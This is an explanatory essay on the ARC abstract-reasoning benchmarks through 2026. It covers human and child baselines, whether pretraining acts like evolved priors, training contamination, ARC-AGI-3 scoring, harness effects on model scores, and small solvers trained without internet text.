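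In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 adults online on all 800 public puzzles, giving most participants five each. With three tries, people solved 76.2 percent of the training puzzles and 64.2 percent of the harder evaluation puzzles. On the first try they solved only 47.8 percent of the evaluation puzzles, and one person in six solved none of theirs. About a quarter of the evaluation group did not finish, so LeGris and colleagues put the true average between 55.9 and 68.9 percent. Yet 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person, though only about ten people tried each one.

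Motivation and supervision may explain some of the difference between studies. Ahn and colleagues report a success rate of about 90 percent for 40 people recruited through a university job board and supervised over video, and about 80 percent for 220 people online. Both groups worked on training puzzles, and the online figure excludes anyone who solved ten or fewer.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles in person. They succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. It used a similar minimum for the games of ARC-AGI-3, each of which ten people tried. When the foundation calls these tests fully solvable by humans, it means that some people can solve each item, not that a typical person could solve them all.

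### Could a five-year-old pass half?

Chollet also told Patel that a five-year-old "could definitely do over 50%" on ARC. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, considered the original puzzles too hard for children and wrote easier ones. Their simplest set had eight puzzles on 3 by 3 grids, with one example each. Visitors to an Amsterdam science museum solved them on a tablet:

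| Age | Correct on the simplest set |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 17.2% |
| 6 to 8 | 49.8% |
| 9 to 11 | 73.9% |
| 12 and over | 80.4% |

This study does not test Chollet's claim directly. The youngest group included three-year-olds, a single example can leave the rule ambiguous, and the children had only one try. The room was noisy, the instructions varied, and parents sometimes helped. Still, the puzzles were much smaller than most of ARC's, and even six- to eight-year-olds solved barely half of them, so Chollet's claim is probably too optimistic.

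If a four-year-old has all the core knowledge an adult needs, as Chollet told Patel, then something else must explain why children's scores rise with age from 17 percent to 74 percent. It could be a growing ability to reason, which ARC should measure. It could also be school, where children learn to follow a worked example, check an answer and keep several steps in mind.

The adult studies can't separate these explanations. The people Ahn and colleagues tested online had an average of 15.3 years of education. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between scores on ARC-AGI-2 and occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This is good evidence that the puzzles need no specialist training, but presumably nearly all the participants had been to school. Patel also mentioned the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores on similar puzzles from one generation to the next, which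 he attributed to the visual patterns children now see on television and elsewhere. Testing adults who never went to school would help show which explanation is right.

### Puzzles by the million

The limits on experience can fail too. Chollet wanted puzzles that were hard to mass-produce, but in 2024 he told Patel that "with enough scale, you can always cheat." He said a developer could write hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand, use a program to make variations on them, and train a model on hundreds of millions, some of which would inevitably resemble the private test puzzles.

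A private test set doesn't prevent this, because the developer only needs to know what kind of puzzle to expect. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a cheaper method, in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions, and trains on its own successful reasoning. The foundation believes leading models have had this kind of practice on the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

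In Chollet's formula, a model with this practice starts the test with higher priors. Chollet accepts some training on ARC-like material, since a language model may need it to learn the relevant core knowledge, but he says learning it surely doesn't take tens of millions of puzzles.

### Reading a grid and seeing one

People see an ARC grid as colored shapes, using a visual system that evolved for such work, while a language model usually receives it as rows of digits. Patel objected that a person would struggle with the digits too, and suggested that models trained on images from the start might do much better.

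Chollet replied that ARC grids are small, have only ten symbols and are easy to write out as a sequence, which is the kind of input these models process well. He added that a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles can solve slight variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids and represent the rules. He thought the models of the time failed because the puzzles were unfamiliar.

His example shows that a model can handle the grids after training on them, but not that it takes in a new one as easily as a person does. Later results mostly support him, though, on whether pictures would help. Opiełka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 that accepts images did worse with pictures than with text. *ARCANA* (2026), a related benchmark, reports that most models' scores fell when they received images as well as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of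 Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), some models that received ConceptARC puzzles as text matched or beat people, so text is no longer a barrier on puzzles of that difficulty.

People still get an advantage from their eyes. The 2019 paper dismisses low-level priors about the senses as too specific to matter in a test of intelligence, but they may save people a lot of work on ARC. Giving people the puzzles as rows of digits would show how much work these priors save.

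### Who may take the test

In the 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that AI systems "with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked" on a test like this, because extra knowledge can produce a high score. Taken literally, this condition excludes nearly every model that companies now test on ARC. He also wrote that systems with fewer priors than people would be at a disadvantage.

A model pretrained on the internet has far more prior knowledge than a newborn or a four-year-old. Most of it is irrelevant to colored grids, but the training data also includes text about geometry and puzzles and a vast amount of computer code. Chollet told Patel that models also train on the public ARC puzzles, which are on the code-sharing site GitHub.

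Chollet has since relaxed the condition. In the interview, he first said he would like to see a language model score 80 percent after training only on material related to core knowledge. When Patel began to object, Chollet rephrased this to allow any training that does not explicitly try to anticipate the test. The foundation applies a similar rule to its official results for ARC-AGI-3, which cover only models that nobody has specially prepared for the games, whatever else those models have learned.

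Failure is therefore easier to interpret than success. Chollet believes language models already have the core knowledge ARC needs. If he is right, a model that fails despite knowing far more than a child must lack something other than knowledge, as he argued in 2024. If a model succeeds, its score alone doesn't show whether it worked out the rule from three examples or already knew most of it.

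## How to read the ARC results of 2024 to 2026

Several years of ARC scores, unlike a single score, allow a rough test of the pretraining analogy. If pretraining does for models what evolution did for people, larger pretrained models should be better at solving unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples. If pretraining mainly stores skills, as Chollet argued in June 2024, larger models should gain little on ARC, and progress should come from test-time adaptation, in which a system learns or searches for a solution while it works on a test puzzle.

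Buckman's version of the analogy also allows for test-time adaptation, since he compares human learning to what a model does with its prompt after training. A model that improves when it has time to work on a puzzle therefore fits both his view and Chollet's. The two views differ more over what size alone can achieve and whether a system needs pretraining at all.

### Years of scaling, then o3

Until late 2024, making models larger did little to raise their ARC scores. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year, scored about 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, had reached about 20 percent on the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, test-time training reached 53.5 percent on the private puzzles. This method adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples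 before the network answers.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private puzzles, a separate set that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test companies' models online. With far more computing power, it scored 87.5 percent. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length in writing before answering. Chollet announced the result and called it a breakthrough. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, and guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, each a sort of program in plain language. He pointed out that it still failed some very easy puzzles, and that OpenAI had trained it on part of the public training set.

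The foundation gives the same explanation in *ARC-AGI-3*. Models without test-time adaptation could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and as of March 2026 the newest such models still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning at test time gave models their first "non-zero fluid intelligence," meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems comparable in importance to the invention of language models. Chollet (2025) wrote in the talk abstract *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization."

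So Chollet's prediction about size held up well. But o3 was a pretrained model, and nobody has shown that its kind of reasoning works without pretraining. The foundation says that reasoning models do well only where the underlying model covers the subject well enough and answers can be checked exactly during training. A supporter of the analogy could reply that evolution alone doesn't solve puzzles either, and that o3, unlike earlier models, had time to use what it gained from pretraining.

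### Harder grids and a lot of practice

Scores fell again with ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 solved 41 percent of ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium, but no more than 3 percent of ARC-AGI-2, as *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports. The new puzzles are less familiar and take people longer to solve, about five minutes on average compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

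NVIDIA's team won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The team generated synthetic puzzles and used test-time training on a 4-billion-parameter model. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, and three other teams passed 85 percent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system achieved this score offline on hidden puzzles. Neither article describes Chen's training data, though the solution is open source.

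Training on ARC data probably explains part of the rise in commercial models' scores. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any colors. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

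ARC Prize also publishes a table that sets models' scores on all three versions side by side. These four entries are from September 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |

The scores in the last column may come from different harnesses (the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions), and ARC-AGI-3 uses a different kind of score. Even so, a model that solves nearly three quarters of ARC-AGI-2 but scores 3 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games has an ability that transfers badly. Practice on grids could explain the gap, and so could a difficulty specific to the games, such as remembering what happened a hundred moves ago.

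### How the games are scored

On ARC-AGI-3, a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. For each level, the foundation ranks the human testers who finished it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as its baseline. If that person needed h actions and the system needs a, the system gets

(h / a)²

for the level. Taking ten times as many actions as the person earns 1 percent. Beating the baseline can raise a level's score slightly above 100 percent, but not the score for the whole game. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

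A system that finishes all five levels of a game with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25 percent. If it finishes only the first three levels at that rate, it scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10 percent. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline on a level. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, just within that limit, would score about 0.27 percent. The scores below 1 percent in early 2026 could therefore come from models that finished some opening levels, which the designers deliberately made easy.

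The baseline is also higher than a typical person's performance because it leaves out everyone who didn't finish the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

Only actions count against a system, so it can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

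### One model, several scores

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for those two later models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and so failed at games they had never seen, whereas people work out such games as they play.

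The harness caused part of the problem. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games and 13.3 percent on the easier public ones. Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

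OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with the same weights, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol could learn the games better than its official score suggested, but without these settings it kept losing what it had learned.

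Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. The headline's comparison is less fair, because it sets Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games, with OpenAI's settings, against an official score of 30.2 percent for Opus 5.

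Custom harnesses can change a score much more. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke University had built while working on three other games. On another game it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the model could read the screen and play well once people had supplied the right strategy, but that such strategies often fail to carry over to new games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Using this harness, two Anthropic models together scored about 99 percent on the public games. The second model replayed the games on which the first had scored below 80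 percent.

By September, a model was doing something similar without such a harness. GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter, which preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction.

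Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum also increased its score with the Standard harness, from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. The cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. That is still about $475 for each of the 55 games, while people trying out games for the foundation earned roughly $13 to $21 per game.

The final results of the year, published on December 4, show the same gap between harnesses. Faisal gives these scores:

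| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Entrants in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose systems have to run offline, got as far as 72.56 percent.

### Learning with frozen weights

Astra's weights don't change during a game. What it learns about the controls, rules and goal is only in its notes and reasoning, so this is the in-context learning that Buckman compares to human learning. The foundation reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels. This was presumably with the Provider Adapter, since a score of 62.7 percent is probably too low for that result.

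In June 2024, Chollet said that a model facing a new task retrieves a stored procedure and fits it to the case. That account is now hard to defend unless the procedure is very general, such as "guess the rules, test the guess, then plan". A procedure that general would be close to a meta-learning prior, as with the translation of Kalamang. To this extent, the results favor the view that pretraining and the later training built on it can produce a good learner.

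These results don't show that Astra started with as little knowledge as a person does, since ARC never measured what Astra already knew. The test also can't rule out that Astra had practiced on similar games, because a company could train a model on thousands of invented ones. In February 2026 Chollet predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if large companies targeted it. Astra mastered it less than six months after the test launched.

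Practice on games probably doesn't fully explain the results, though. The foundation links them to the year's mathematical discoveries, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and thinks both required finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. Nobody could have practiced that proof in advance. But models have read a great deal of mathematics and can check their answers in it, and the foundation's own account says reasoning models need both conditions.

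### Solvers that never read the internet

Systems trained without internet text give better evidence of how much knowledge the puzzles need. The most extreme is CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu published in 2025. It starts from random weights on every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the examples. The Tiny Recursive Model trains on public puzzles, along with rotated and recolored copies, and improves its answer by running a small network repeatedly. ARC Prize lists its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, as the first-place winner among the 2025 papers.

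Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from the training puzzles and the examples in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules using hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge.

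| Solver | Size | Learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters | The puzzle at hand | 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | Public puzzles and altered copies | 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Vakde's transformer | Small | About 1,000 puzzles | 44% on ARC-AGI-1, 7% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| AlexNot | No network | Nothing; its makers wrote in the priors | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 |

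These scores are for public evaluation puzzles, so they are not directly comparable with scores on the private or semi-private sets. Still, a network with 76,000 parameters and no earlier training solved about a fifth of the public evaluation puzzles, while GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the internet, scored about 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. For those puzzles at least, vast knowledge was not necessary and did not help much. This is good evidence for Chollet's claim that a little prior knowledge helps a great deal on ARC.

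But these solvers start with built-in assumptions. Liao and Gu designed a network that treats colors and directions alike until the examples show a difference, and the rotated copies teach the Tiny Recursive Model that a rule usually still holds when the grid is rotated. People chose these assumptions with ARC in mind. Counting parameters or puzzles leaves out their design work, just as it leaves out evolution's part in shaping the brain. Vakde also notes that every concept in the evaluation set already occurs in the training set, which makes ARC-AGI-1 easier for any solver that trains on that set.

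Until recently, small solvers did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard, higher than the 2025 winner had scored on the private puzzles. The model had no internet pretraining, but it may have trained on large numbers of synthetic puzzles, and Faisal gives no details of the data. The gap between its score and GPT-6's 95.0 percent, again on a different test, could reflect useful knowledge from pretraining, more practice or more computing power.

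Small networks can also score points on the games without understanding much. In a 2025 trial competition with three hidden games, the winner used a small network that learned by trial and error which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58 percent, more than any leading model scored at the launch in March, though on different games. The foundation says the winner's strategy was to explore as many actions as possible in the hope of winning by chance.

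### What Chollet has changed his mind about

In December 2024, Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but he did not change his view of pretraining. The Decoder reports that in 2025 he argued that larger models alone no longer brought progress in real intelligence, and that future systems should combine the pattern recognition of neural networks with step-by-step symbolic reasoning. Astra's logical rules fit that proposal fairly well, although they came from a language model.

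His foundation has also changed what it says models lack. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models' reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remains tied to what they know, and that they were still far from the efficient adaptation that produces fundamentally new ideas. By December the foundation had accepted that leading models could work through open problems once someone had stated them formally. It calls what is still missing the "invention gap", and now plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether a system can come up with new ideas. A failure on that test would be harder to connect to the dispute over evolution, which began with how few examples a child needs to learn what other people already know.
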